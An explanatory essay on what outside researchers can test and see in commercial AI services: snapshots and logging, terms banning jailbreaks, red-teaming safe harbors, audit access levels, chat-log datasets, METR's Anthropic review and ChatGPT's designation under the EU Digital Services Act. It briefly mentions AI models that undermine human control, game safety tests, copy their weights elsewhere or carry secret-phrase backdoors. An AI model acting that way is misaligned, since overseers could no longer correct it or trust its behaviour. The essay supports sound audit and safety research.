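The easiest precaution is to use a dated snapshot of the model. This avoids announced updates that change which model a name such as "latest" refers to, but snapshots eventually expire, and outsiders can't verify that nothing else in the service has changed. Ordinary ChatGPT users can't choose a snapshot, so snapshots are of limited use for studying the app.

Full logs preserve evidence that a snapshot can't. A team should save every prompt and reply, along with the date, model name, provider, system prompt and settings, and do the same for any AI judge. As with Codex, this lets others check an analysis after the model is no longer available, but they can't try new prompts on it.

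Whether the model reasons before it answers can change a study's result, so that setting is worth recording. Kaplan fine-tuned a small Qwen model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's behavior looked the same as if it had been trained only on correct advice until 90 percent of the training examples were harmful. With reasoning off, its behavior got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. A second team that used a different setting could therefore reach the opposite conclusion about the same model.

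Repeating a test shows how much its results vary when the model hasn't been updated. Kaplan recommends testing the same model twice and checking that the measured difference is close to zero. In Kaplan's experiments, most of the noise came from the tested model rather than the AI judge, so asking more questions improved precision more than a better judge would. Repeating a test on different days also helps separate ordinary variation from a sudden change. But repetition can't identify the cause of a change, and a team that didn't repeat its original test can't do so after the model is retired.

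As a control, researchers can download an open-weight model, run it themselves, and give it the same prompts as the commercial chatbot in March and September. If its measured refusal rate also rises, the rise probably comes from their own software or the judge. They should also keep using the same version of the program that runs the model, since new versions can affect its answers. This is a good test of the method, but it can't replace a study of ChatGPT if the question is how ChatGPT treats its users.

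Researchers who need the original commercial model depend on the provider to preserve it. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It named the loss of research on past models as one reason, but didn't promise researchers access. Keeping many models available is expensive, and Anthropic said it was exploring ways to offer selected ones after retirement. Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the company's full retirement process, in January 2026 (*An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*).

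Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* praised Anthropic's promise as going further than other AI companies, but called for practical ways to use old models. *On model weight preservation* raises the opposite concern, that keeping a dangerous model's weights could be reckless because someone might steal them or the AI might copy itself elsewhere. That objection is serious for a model that could help build biological weapons, but weak for one that a company sold for years and retired to save money.

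A provider could give approved researchers slow, limited access to those older models without keeping a full public service running. It would also need to preserve the system prompts, filters and routing rules, because with the weights alone, a second team could rerun a test of the model but not of the app that people used.

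## What may outsiders test and see in a company's AI system?

While a commercial AI model is still running, anyone with an account can question it. But the company's terms restrict what researchers may ask and how they may collect the answers. Researchers also can't tell from the answers alone why the model gave them or what other people ask it.

### What the terms forbid

To test a chatbot's safeguards, researchers have to try to get past them. One way is jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that the model gives an answer it should refuse. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans jailbreaking without the company's prior authorization. According to ConductAtlas' *AI governance observatory*, the policy's latest revision took effect on November 12, 2026. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individual ChatGPT users outside most of Europe, forbid bypassing any safety measure and make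 no exception for research. OpenAI's 2025 agreement for business customers had the same ban.

Google's December 2024 policy on generative AI banned manipulating a model into breaking the rules, but said Google might make exceptions for scientific or educational purposes. In 2025, xAI let people bypass its safeguards only if they belonged to an official red team (a group that attacks a system to find its flaws) or otherwise had the company's approval. AI as Normal Technology's *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming* lists Meta among the companies whose terms often prohibit research into such flaws. Meta has less control over models it has released for download, such as Llama, because it can't suspend someone who runs one on their own computer.

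Researchers can break other rules without ever attempting a jailbreak. Anthropic's ban on creating disinformation lists no exception for research, so a political scientist could break it just by testing how readily Claude writes false claims about voting. Anthropic also forbids using Claude to get around other platforms' terms. That rule could cover asking Claude to write a scraper for X, even where the law allows scraping.

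*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared five companies' terms from November 2025. The five included the Chinese company DeepSeek but not Meta. Anthropic's terms were the most detailed, and Google's were spread across several documents. Vague terms aren't necessarily more permissive, because researchers have to guess how the company will interpret them.

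OpenAI's terms for individuals ban automatic collection of ChatGPT's answers, but its *Business Terms* let customers collect data through the API. A team that wants to study the app within the rules may therefore have to copy answers by hand, as Kirgis and colleagues did.

Publishing is easier with OpenAI's output than with X's data. OpenAI says users own the answers they receive, and its terms for individuals don't require them to get approval before publishing findings. However, the business terms allow customers to train a classifier on OpenAI's output only if they don't distribute the classifier to third parties. A team that trained a hate-speech detector on labels from GPT couldn't give it to another team to check.

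Any of these companies can end a study by closing an account. Anthropic may limit or suspend access if it suspects a violation. OpenAI may do so after a breach, or if it decides someone's use could cause harm, but it lets users appeal. xAI's revised terms, which took effect on October 12, 2026, under the name SpaceXSI, require disputes to be heard in Texas courts, according to ConductAtlas.

### A safe harbor for good-faith testing

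*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI companies make two promises to people who test released systems in good faith. The legal safe harbor is a promise not to sue researchers who follow the company's disclosure policy, which sets rules for testing and for reporting flaws. The technical safe harbor protects their accounts from suspension. A company could implement the technical safe harbor by letting universities or nonprofits vouch for researchers, or by giving suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal.

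Protecting researchers' accounts matters more for chatbots than for social media, because many posts are public but a researcher usually needs an account to get any answers from a leading model. Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen, one of Longpre's coauthors, after he showed that its image generator could reproduce scenes from films.

It is harder to say how much research the terms have prevented. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers delay projects, choose safer topics or share findings only with close contacts, but they base this on informal discussions among themselves and colleagues. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports that more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal, so concern was clearly widespread.

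Companies have a good reason to restrict jailbreaking. A general ban lets them suspend someone seeking weapon instructions without first proving their intent. A safe harbor could give the same person an excuse. Longpre and colleagues would protect only testing designed to avoid harm and used mainly to improve safety, but a company can't tell from a prompt whether a test meets those conditions. Having a university vouch for testers would help, though it would favor those with an affiliation.

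The companies also want to stop competitors from training models on their output. This is a reasonable commercial aim, but it doesn't justify suspending someone who is only counting how often a chatbot refuses requests.

In 2025, Longpre and many of the same researchers published a follow-up, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, about what should happen once someone finds a flaw. It proposes a standard report that records the system, its version and the steps to reproduce the problem. It also calls for companies to accept reports about many kinds of flaws, not just security holes, and for a shared center to pass reports on. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, so telling only one company may leave the rest exposed.

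Companies have adopted parts of these proposals. In July 2023, several promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, but almost a year later the Federation of American Scientists judged that few had done so. In 2024, OpenAI extended its protection for security researchers to some academic work on model safety. Anthropic and OpenAI have since paid selected testers to find jailbreaks involving biological weapons. Google's AI bug bounty, launched in October 2025, excluded jailbreaks. Anthropic also lets users in cybersecurity and the life sciences apply for looser safeguards. These programs are useful, but the company chooses the topic and often the participants.

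The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) comes closest to the original proposal. It is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed its safety chapter, promising to give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, and not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as reporting flaws responsibly. Meta refused to sign the code. The companies still select the evaluators, and it is unclear how many people have obtained access this way.

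### What black-box access can establish

A researcher with an ordinary account has black-box access, which means they can send inputs and read outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that this should be the minimum for any audit. Auditors can ask new questions as often as they like and don't need to know how the model works. The paper adds that the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. That holds only if the auditor tests the same system that people use, and a test through an API may not.

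Black-box testing is good at proving that a failure can happen, since one clear example is enough. It is much weaker at showing that failures are rare. Suppose an auditor draws 1,000 prompts at random from those that users really send, and none produces a harmful answer. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

That chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.003. The auditor can therefore say with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than 0.3 percent of answers are harmful. In a service that handles a billion messages a day, almost three million answers a day could still be harmful.

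Some failures are almost impossible to find with black-box tests. If someone had trained a model to misbehave only after a secret phrase, testers would have to guess the phrase. These tests also rarely show which part of the system caused a refusal.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, therefore argue for deeper access. They distinguish these levels:

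| Access | What the auditor gets | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Evidence of how the system behaves on the prompts tried |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible words | Signs of small changes that don't alter the text |
| White-box | The model's weights and internal calculations, and the ability to fine-tune it | Stronger attacks, tests for hidden abilities and a better chance of finding causes |
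| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, internal test results and deployment records | Evidence of how the company built the system and what it knew |

The last level is access to the company's documents, which doesn't require access to the model. The documents could show whether the company already knew about a dangerous ability that an auditor found through white-box access, but an auditor who had only the documents would have to trust the company's tests.

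Companies fear that white-box access would let someone steal a model worth billions of dollars. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors don't need their own copy, because they could run tests on the company's servers or in a secure room. The company would then control whether anyone could repeat the work, as with Meta's clean room.

Even full access might not answer the hardest questions yet. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. It is also hard to tell whether training has made models safer or just taught them to do well on the tests.

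### Who is in the chat logs?

The calculation above assumes that the auditor has a random sample of real prompts. Only the companies have one, so outsiders rely on public logs, donated chats or the companies' own studies.

For *WildChat* (2024), Zhao, Ren and colleagues offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a website and asked visitors for permission to publish their chats. They collected about a million conversations from roughly 200,000 IP addresses. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, contains a million conversations with 25 models, mostly from a site where visitors compare chatbots.

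Anyone who accepts the license can download these logs, so a second team can rerun an analysis on the same text. But the people who seek out such sites include many developers, hobbyists and people who want to use GPT-4 anonymously. In *WildChat*, automatic filters flagged more than 10 percent of users' messages as toxic, which would be a poor estimate of the rate for ChatGPT as a whole.

Donated chats come from the app that people normally use, and researchers can ask the donors about their lives. But like people who donate their platform data, these donors aren't typical users. Chats can also be too private to publish, in which case other teams can't check how the researchers classified them.

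OpenAI has much better data than outsiders do. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, sampled about 1.1 million conversations and found that the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53 to 73 percent in a year. To protect privacy, AI models classified the messages and no researcher read them. The study left out minors, deleted chats, banned accounts and people who had opted out of having their chats used for training. Leaving out banned accounts could matter a great deal in a study of misuse, though it makes little difference to an estimate of how many people ask for recipes.

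The team published the instructions it gave the classifying models and compared their labels with human judgments on messages from *WildChat*. Outsiders can repeat that comparison, but they have to trust the 73 percent figure because they can't rerun the classification on ChatGPT's own messages.

Anthropic uses a system called Clio, described by Tamkin, McCain and colleagues in a 2024 paper of the same name. Claude summarizes each conversation without personal details, and software groups similar summaries. Claude then names the groups, and the system drops any that contain too few users. In a test on about 20,000 invented conversations, Clio recovered the known mix of topics with 94 percent accuracy. Accuracy may be lower on real conversations, which are messier.

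| Source | Whose chats it covers | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| *WildChat* | Visitors who accepted free access in return for publication | The conversations, labels and analysis |
| *LMSYS-Chat-1M* | Mainly people comparing chatbots | The conversations and analysis |
| Donated chats | Volunteers, often paid | Whatever the donors allow researchers to share |
| *How People Use ChatGPT* | Adults on ChatGPT's consumer plans, with exclusions | The method, but not the results |
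| Anthropic's usage studies | Mostly users of Claude's own app | The method and published totals, but not the chats |

One company's study can't substitute for another's. OpenAI's study classed about 4 percent of messages as computer programming, while Anthropic's first economic study in 2025 put about 37 percent of Claude conversations under computer and mathematical work. The figures differ partly because Claude is especially popular with programmers and partly because the studies used different categories. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much each reason contributes without both sets of chats.

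### Unequal access to Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, the main source of *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, also became a widely cited ranking of AI models. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed about two million of these comparisons.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that Chatbot Arena had let a few companies test many private versions of a model and publish only the scores they chose. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. The paper also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30 percent.

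Testing many versions can raise a company's score even if none is better than the others. Suppose 27 equally good versions get scores that vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, the highest score will be about 10 points too high.

LMArena, which runs the site, replied that any company could request private tests. It saw no point in publishing scores for unreleased models, because nobody else could try them. It also argued that any advantage from picking the best version fades as people vote on the released model. This is a good response to the concern that a version scored well by luck, because new votes correct a lucky score.

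It doesn't address the complaint about data, which is that a company that sees more of the Arena's prompts can train its models to please the Arena's visitors. In one experiment, adding Arena data to a model's training more than doubled its win rate on a related benchmark. LMArena objected that this benchmark uses a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge instead of human voters, so the gain in the real ranking may be smaller. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticized, but the Arena didn't dispute that it had allowed private testing.

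### What METR saw inside Anthropic

A company can also let a few outside reviewers in. The nonprofit METR examined whether AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, which no outsider could have measured with a chatbot account. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal test results, computing and staffing data, and employee surveys. The team also interviewed about 15 employees.

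METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the models had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the previous two. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current speed-up to help from AI.

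Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Anthropic said the redactions withheld details that could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

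The redactions matter because the result depends heavily on the method. Lorica reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and 1.4 times when it included other companies' models. An estimate of 1.1 would leave hardly any acceleration to explain. METR had reasons for settling on about two, but readers can't weigh most of the evidence, and METR acknowledged that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

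There is good evidence that METR forms its own views of Anthropic's claims. In May, METR (2026) said an earlier Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on both the public version of the company's August report and a private one. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. It also found that the public report understated the acceleration, which someone who had read only that report couldn't have discovered.

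METR doesn't accept payment for this work, though companies give it access and free use of their models, as Chan and Huamani note. It still needs to be invited, as did the academics who studied Facebook with Meta's help in 2020.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to give METR's staff employee-like access and let them publish their conclusions. The security argument is convincing for instructions on building weapons, but less so for evidence about the pace of research, where Anthropic's stated concern is other developers. Still, anyone worried about a race between companies might also want to keep that evidence private.

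Cotra objects to relying on reviewers' private judgment while the science is so immature. Experts can't develop shared standards if they can't see and dispute each other's evidence. A second evaluator with the same access could rerun METR's analysis to check its calculations without publishing the data, but the wider field still couldn't challenge the choice of evidence.

### Auditors are getting more access than researchers

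New laws and promises mostly strengthen this kind of privileged review. According to Anthropic, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, pledging to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported on December 3 that six of them, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, had agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year. Illinois has gone further by requiring annual independent audits of large AI developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

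Such audits could correct a weakness in companies' safety frameworks. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that these frameworks sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits. But an auditor usually checks whether a company has met a standard or kept its promises. A researcher may want to ask something the standard doesn't cover, such as whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice in Turkish than in English.

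Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to do it, and demand access to the model through an API or to its source code. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. Neither law lets a university team demand a model's weights, its chat logs or the evidence behind an audit.

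The EU's Code of Practice provides for some independent evaluators to have access to a company's AI system, but only with the company's approval. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets researchers apply to a regulator instead, and that route now covers ChatGPT.

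## What does the Digital Services Act open up in ChatGPT and other AI services?

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first generative AI service in the strictest tier of the DSA. The Commission designated Reddit and the gaming service Roblox as very large online platforms the same day (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*).

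OpenAI had reported an average of 159.1 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to March 2026, more than three times the threshold of 45 million. The average for the six months to September was 185.6 million, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. Reddit had 57.2 million users and Roblox 46.6 million, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

All three services have four months from notification to comply with the extra duties. The Commission's announcement gives the deadline as January 2027. Some news reports, such as Creatives Unite's *Commission* (2026), give it as the end of November, but that is only three months after the designation.

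### Why a chatbot counts as a search engine

The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" and returns results "in any format". According to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, the Commission reasoned that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that meets this definition because it responds to prompts partly by searching the web. *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) notes that OpenAI didn't contest the label.

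The EU's AI Act supports this reasoning. Under Recital 119, a chatbot can provide a search engine if it searches websites and combines the results into a single answer. Mast (2026), in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, also considers the classification defensible, partly because many people already use ChatGPT as a search engine.

However, lawmakers wrote the DSA for services that pass on other people's content, and ChatGPT writes its own. In Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, the legal scholar Marco Bassini points out that compiling other people's content is hard to separate from editorial work. That difficulty matters little when ChatGPT summarizes five web pages and links to them, but much more when it answers without looking anything up.

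### Does the designation cover ordinary chat?

A chatbot can reinforce a user's delusions without searching the web. If the designation covers only search, researchers may have no right to data about such conversations, even though harm to mental well-being is one of the DSA's systemic risks. When Mast commented on September 2, the Commission had published a press release but not the decision, so lawyers had little text to interpret.

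Article 34 of the DSA requires a company to assess risks from its designated service and from "related systems". *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) suggests that ChatGPT's ordinary chat function could be one of these systems. If so, vetted researchers could request data about chat as well, because Article 40(4) covers research into the risks listed in Article 34.

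They also argue that even if chat isn't a related system, OpenAI must assess how the design of its search service creates risks. The model writes the search answers, so its training and the way it ranks sources would still be relevant to that assessment.

The narrower reading is that the DSA applies to ChatGPT only when it searches. Before the designation, law professor Joan Barata said that only some of ChatGPT's features are strictly search (quoted in Jahangir, 2025, *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA. What Does That Mean?*). OpenAI's user figures likewise cover only "our online search features". Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging service, a comparison that fits this reading better than their own.

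Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) take the broadest view in *Between search and platform*, arguing that ChatGPT works like a search engine even offline, because the model was trained on much of the web and answers the same kinds of questions. This stretches the definition of a search engine too far, because a model that answers from memory doesn't search any websites.

A better practical argument for treating ChatGPT as one service is that it can search automatically, without users having to choose a search mode. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that it does so for 46 percent of prompts. Suppose someone asks ten questions about an antidepressant and ChatGPT searches for four of them. On the narrow reading, a researcher could request records of those four answers but not the other six, although each answer may depend on what came before. OpenAI could also reduce researchers' rights, even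 unintentionally, by releasing a model that searches less.

The Commission told Jahangir in 2025 that a language model could be in scope "if it is integrated into a service that is designated". That statement supports access to information about the model behind search answers, but doesn't settle whether chat without search is covered. MLex reports that a cross-party group of EU lawmakers has asked the Commission whether search and chat are one service or two. No public answer appears to have resolved the question.

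### What is public when every answer is private?

Article 40(12) entitles researchers to data that a service makes publicly accessible. Anyone can open a public post on X, but ChatGPT generates each answer for one user, so there is no public collection of answers to request. The DSA doesn't specify how the rule applies to a chatbot, so the rest of this section is interpretation.

The most obvious candidates are custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that paying users set up with their own instructions and can publish for any registered user to find. A team studying mental health could ask for a list of public GPTs that present themselves as therapists, along with any descriptions and usage figures ChatGPT displays. The GPTs' instructions would be harder to get, since people who can use a GPT can't necessarily read them.

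Shared conversations are a harder case because anyone with the link can open one, but ChatGPT has no public directory of them. Lorente and Gardhouse conclude that these links don't yet amount to distribution to the public, which is the DSA's test for an online platform. Article 40(12) uses different words, so a researcher could still argue that the conversations are publicly accessible. But someone who sends a friend a link to a conversation about an illness hasn't agreed to be studied, so OpenAI would have a good reason to object.

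The most useful question is whether researchers' own test conversations with ChatGPT count as publicly accessible data. They could, because anyone can ask ChatGPT for an answer. Google results pages are similar, since they don't exist until someone types a query but anyone can get one. If the conversations do count, the Commission's position in the X case, that a company can't use its contract to stop eligible researchers from scraping public data, would apply to ChatGPT too. Those researchers could then automate tests of the app despite OpenAI's ban on automatic collection.

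OpenAI could reply that an answer only becomes data once someone requests it, and that Article 40(12) gives access to what a service displays, not a right to run experiments on it. The analogy is strongest for search answers from a new account and weakest for answers shaped by a user's saved "memory". No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the question. Even if researchers won this argument, they would learn nothing about other people's conversations, and a second team repeating the study would get new answers instead of the original ones.

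### What OpenAI's internal records could show

Researchers who want non-public data would need approval from Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, because OpenAI's EU company is in Dublin. The European Commission's examples of data they can request, such as moderation records and A/B tests, mostly suit social networks and online shops. Each row of this table is an interpretation of how those examples might apply to ChatGPT.

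| Possible request | What it could show | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Source selection | Which pages ChatGPT retrieved, and which it cited | Whether OpenAI keeps these records, and trade secrets |
| Aggregated query logs | What people ask about, and how often ChatGPT searches | Whether prompts that trigger no search are covered |
| Safety-filter records | What the filters blocked, by topic and language | Whether the details would help people evade the filters |
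| Version histories | When OpenAI changed the model, system prompt, filters or router | Trade secrets, and whether changes outside search are covered |

Source selection has the clearest connection to search. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI should assess how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects media pluralism, one of the risk areas listed in the DSA. An outsider can count how often ChatGPT cites a newspaper, but can't tell why an answer leaves that newspaper out. The publisher may have opted out, the search may not have found the article, or the model may have received the article but used other sources. OpenAI could explain only some of these omissions, because ChatGPT relies partly on outside search providers and OpenAI may not hold their ranking records.

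Query logs would provide the representative sample of users that public chat collections lack. Without reading anyone's messages, researchers could use weekly counts of election questions by country, with small groups removed, to see where wrong answers would do the most harm. But they would have to trust OpenAI's classification of the questions unless they could check a sample in a secure environment. Some conversations would be deleted before researchers got access, since OpenAI keeps temporary chats for 30 days and an application can take months.

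Filter records could reveal both when a filter blocks something it should allow and when it allows something it should block. If ChatGPT refuses a question about abortion in Polish but answers it in English, a tester can't tell from the replies whether a filter or the model caused the difference. The records could show which it was, and how common such refusals are among real users. OpenAI would have a reasonable case for withholding the exact filter rules, but not for withholding totals.

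A version history, listing the dates of changes and the components affected, would be the best first request for anyone concerned with reproducibility. Researchers could use it to see which component OpenAI had changed before a rise in refusals. It needs no personal data and would reveal few trade secrets. A second team couldn't rerun an old test with it, but could check whether they were testing the same system.

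Researchers might also seek the training data or the model's weights. Natali Helberger, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, told Jahangir that Article 40 could extend to these if researchers needed them to identify a systemic risk or assess a company's response to it, though she raised this as an open question. A regulator would have to weigh such access against security and trade secrets, so applicants would need to explain why tests on OpenAI's own servers weren't enough.

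Advertising data may be easier to get because the DSA requires a public archive of ads. A week before the designation, OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT across 31 European markets. Advertisers supply "context hints" describing the conversations where they want their ads to appear. Olaizola Rosenblat argues that the archive should include these hints, which could show whether a company asked to advertise beside conversations about health symptoms. She thinks OpenAI may object because the DSA's wording refers to ads aimed at particular groups of users.

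### AI Overviews and Grok

The hybrid-service problem is smaller when a company adds AI to a service that the Commission has already designated. Google Search, for example, was designated years ago, and its AI Overviews show summaries above the ordinary links. The German nonprofit AlgorithmWatch worries that people read these summaries instead of visiting the news sites they draw on.

AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* describes one of the first requests under Article 40(4), which the group made in the week the system opened in October 2025. AlgorithmWatch asked how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stay on Google and read the summary. It sent the request to Germany's coordinator for an initial assessment.

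AlgorithmWatch has said only that it requested vetted-researcher access. As of early December 2026, no regulator appeared to have approved that request or any other application for non-public data. Vermeulen and Lemoine, however, wrote on September 4, 2026, that AlgorithmWatch was already using its "vetted-researcher access".

Even if AlgorithmWatch gets the figures, they may not show how much traffic publishers lose because of the summaries. Suppose people click a link after 30 percent of searches with an AI Overview and 50 percent of searches without one. The summaries may not account for all of that gap, because Google may show them more often for simple questions, such as the height of a mountain, which people often settle without clicking anything. If Google randomly withheld the summaries from some users, the results would be much better evidence, and researchers could request them.

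AlgorithmWatch's searches also show how quickly the evidence can change. In September 2025, several AI Overviews still listed Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor. Summaries on political topics later became harder to trigger. AlgorithmWatch had joined a complaint to the German regulator in the meantime, but said it couldn't tell whether the complaint was the reason.

Grok is easier to study in one respect, because when someone tags it in a public post on X, its answer appears as a public reply with a date and a link that other people can open. A Commission source quoted by Agence Europe contrasted ChatGPT with Grok because Grok is part of a social network. Grok's public replies would most naturally count as public data under Article 40(12), like any other post on X, although the Commission doesn't appear to have ruled on them specifically.

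A team could therefore collect Grok's replies about an election and let others check the same texts. It could also look for sudden shifts in tone, like those that followed changes to Grok's system prompt in 2025. But the replies don't include the system prompt, and people may ask different questions in public than in private. Like other posts, the replies also become unavailable if users or X delete them. To study private conversations with Grok, researchers would need to make a request under Article 40(4), and it is unclear whether X's designation covers Grok's separate app.

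### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act doesn't give independent researchers a right of access like the one in Article 40 of the DSA. It requires AI companies to manage risks and, for general-purpose models, to prepare technical documentation, as Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* explains. Researchers can't demand to see that documentation. Mast sensibly suggests using the AI Act to address risks in the model and the DSA to address how people use the service built on it.

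According to Forkast, under Recital 118 of the AI Act, AI built into a designated search engine is presumed to meet the Act's risk-management duties if the company complies with the DSA's, except for risks outside the DSA's scope. OpenAI's risk assessment under the DSA could therefore cover much of what both laws require, which makes it more important that outsiders can check the evidence behind it.

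Neither law helps much with a chatbot that the Commission hasn't designated. A team comparing ChatGPT with a smaller rival could request internal records from OpenAI but would need the other company to share its records voluntarily. Mast expects the Commission to designate more chatbots with search functions as they pass 45 million users.

### What researchers can use in January 2027

In late November 2026, OpenAI's DSA page had a contact point for authorities, a form for reporting illegal content and the latest user figures, but no instructions for researchers. The new duties don't apply until January, so this isn't a violation. No application for ChatGPT data appears to be public yet.

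OpenAI will have to publish a data catalogue, as other designated services do. If the catalogue lists only search data, researchers will know that OpenAI favors the narrow reading of its designation. Any access will come too late for some older models. OpenAI will remove the GPT-4o snapshots from its API in mid-January, for example, probably months before the regulator decides on any application.

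Reddit's designation could help sooner because its posts are plainly public. From January, Reddit will have to give eligible researchers access under Article 40(12). The Commission's position in the X case suggests that Reddit can't charge them restrictive fees or ban them from scraping in its terms. The access should include old posts that anyone can still open but that Reddit's API no longer lists, though that too is an interpretation.

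Comments that moderators have removed are no longer public, so researchers would have to request them under Article 40(4). The Dutch regulator would decide, because Reddit's EU company is in the Netherlands. Such a request could recover evidence that studies of Reddit now lose, if Reddit still has the text. Requests for comments that users deleted themselves would be harder to justify, because those users chose to withdraw them.
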